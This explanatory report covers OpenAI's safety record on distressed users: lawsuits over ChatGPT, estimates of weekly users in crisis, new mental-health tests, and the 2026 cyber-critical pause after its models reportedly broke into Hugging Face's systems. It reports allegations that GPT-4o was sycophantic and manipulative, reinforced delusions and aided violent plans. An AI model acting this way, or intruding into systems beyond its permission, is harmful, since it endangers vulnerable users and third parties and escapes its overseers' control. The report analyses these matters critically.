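Seven more lawsuits followed in California on 6 November, on behalf of teenagers and adults. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). California had already passed its law on companion chatbots.

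### What the weekly percentages mean in people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated what percentage of users showed signs of crisis in a given week. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT had 800m weekly users (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). By December 2026 it had more than 1.2bn, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). The last column of the table assumes that the percentages stayed the same, which nobody outside the company can check.

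| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800m users | People, at 1.2bn users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2m | 1.8m |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2m | 1.8m |

Only about one ChatGPT user in 670 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that is more than a million people a week. If ChatGPT had responded badly to 1% of them, that would have been 12,000 people a week.

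The rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign. The estimates also don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many people would have been in crisis anyway and some may have received useful help from the chatbot.

Something so rare is also hard to measure, because a few mistakes among the healthy majority can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 0.02% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that OpenAI's system detected 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. It would flag 0.018% + 0.05%, or about 0.07% of users, but the true number would be 160,000 people instead of 560,000. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false positives and that its estimates may change significantly. Its system could also be missing people who hide their distress.

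The framework's definition of severe harm does not by itself clearly exclude harm to distressed users, because individual cases could in principle add up to meet it. If ChatGPT's responses led to death or grave injury for one in 10,000 of the 1.2m people who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, that would be 120 people a week and more than 6,000 a year. Nobody has established such a rate, and it could be far lower.

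The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable probably does more to exclude harm to distressed users, because that harm builds up over many conversations and the company can correct a model with an update. OpenAI's later governance framework has a much lower threshold, similar to SB 53's, but the deaths or losses must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate deaths would not qualify.

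### The tests added in October 2025

OpenAI announced in the same October post that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. It already had tests for self-harm. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and family doctors helped it define good responses and judge the results.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one released on 3 October. It scores each version by the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules.

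| Test | 15 August model | 3 October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 51% | 98% |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 27% | 93% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87% | 93% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 81% | 89% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after the August model launched, then ran them on it. The low starting scores exaggerate how badly that model behaved in ordinary use, because the company built the tests from cases its existing models handled poorly. Almost any different model would have scored better on them.

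The clinicians' comparison showed a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is older than the model in the table. The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of judgements, so they partly disagreed about what counts as a good response.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the addendum gives a score below which the company would refuse to release a model. For biological weapons, by contrast, OpenAI has committed to hold back a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards are ready. Adding emotional reliance to the standard tests let OpenAI see the problem before a release, but it did not give the staff who worry about it the same formal power to stop the release.

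### The framework in use in 2026

In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the company's newest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, but continued some work on Astra under tighter security.

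OpenAI later confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. It was the first time the company had rated a model Critical, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that at the end of September the company was still working out how to codify its new practices. In both areas, OpenAI strengthened its preparations after something had gone wrong.

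### The suits by state attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In September, lawyers filed 30 suits for victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which eight people died. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT induced the attacker to carry out the shooting, The Guardian (2026) reported.

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about these risks and of collecting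 children's personal information without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

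The states want civil penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports. These attorneys general evidently saw no need to choose between protecting teenagers and preventing a loss of control, since they used a complaint about the first to raise the second.

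Suits like these can also give a company a strong financial reason to protect users. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states' suits came after Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety.

### Whether catastrophe work displaced user protection

The gap in OpenAI's testing is the best evidence that warnings of catastrophe crowded out work on present harms. By April 2025, OpenAI had expert-written tests for five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to releasing the agent. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it had no standard test for emotional reliance or psychosis, although ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users.

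A shortage of specialists probably did not cause this gap. Experts in biological weapons and computer security could not easily have done the work of psychiatrists, and OpenAI found clinicians outside the company. It had also said when it launched GPT-5, before the Raine family sued, that it was working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. Executives may have thought of safety mainly as preventing catastrophe and so asked for these tests too late. In that case, concern about catastrophe would have crowded out attention to users' distress, but no published document shows that this happened.

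Commercial pressure explains more of OpenAI's record than concern about catastrophe does. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' doubts when it released the GPT-4o update. In October 2025 Altman wrote that restrictions to protect people's mental health had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", in a post quoted by HODL FM. This trade-off between protecting vulnerable users and pleasing everyone else did not involve catastrophe. Arizona's suit also alleges that commercial priorities overshadowed safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

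The same pressure seems to have affected work on catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. In August 2026 the newspaper reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes it as the third such group OpenAI had disbanded, at a time when the company was preparing to go public and Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests".

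OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and says that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The Next Web points out that placing this work closer to the engineers could make it more effective. But Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI until he resigned in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was ignoring safety in favour of "shiny products". If Leike is right, both kinds of safety work were losing resources to products. There is no sign that the staff or money taken from catastrophe teams went to protecting distressed users.

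Competition for computing power may become more serious. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of powerful models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Some of that could have gone to user-safety tests, although research and products would probably have taken most of it. The company introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers in the same month that it paused training, so the extra spending on preventing catastrophe did not stop all new work on user protection.

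Other companies divide these harms differently. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework for severe risks in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. Anthropic has a separate policy for catastrophic risks, but in August 2025 it described a single Safeguards team that dealt with both biological weapons and conversations about self-harm. A shared team can reuse its tools for detecting dangerous conversations, but it also has to decide which danger to work on first.

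None of the three companies appears to publish how many people it assigns to each kind of work. Even OpenAI's employees may not know. One former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that siloed information about safety procedures made it hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept its promises, or who was responsible. The lawsuits could produce better evidence, because courts can order OpenAI to hand over staffing records and internal messages about why it released GPT-4o when it did.
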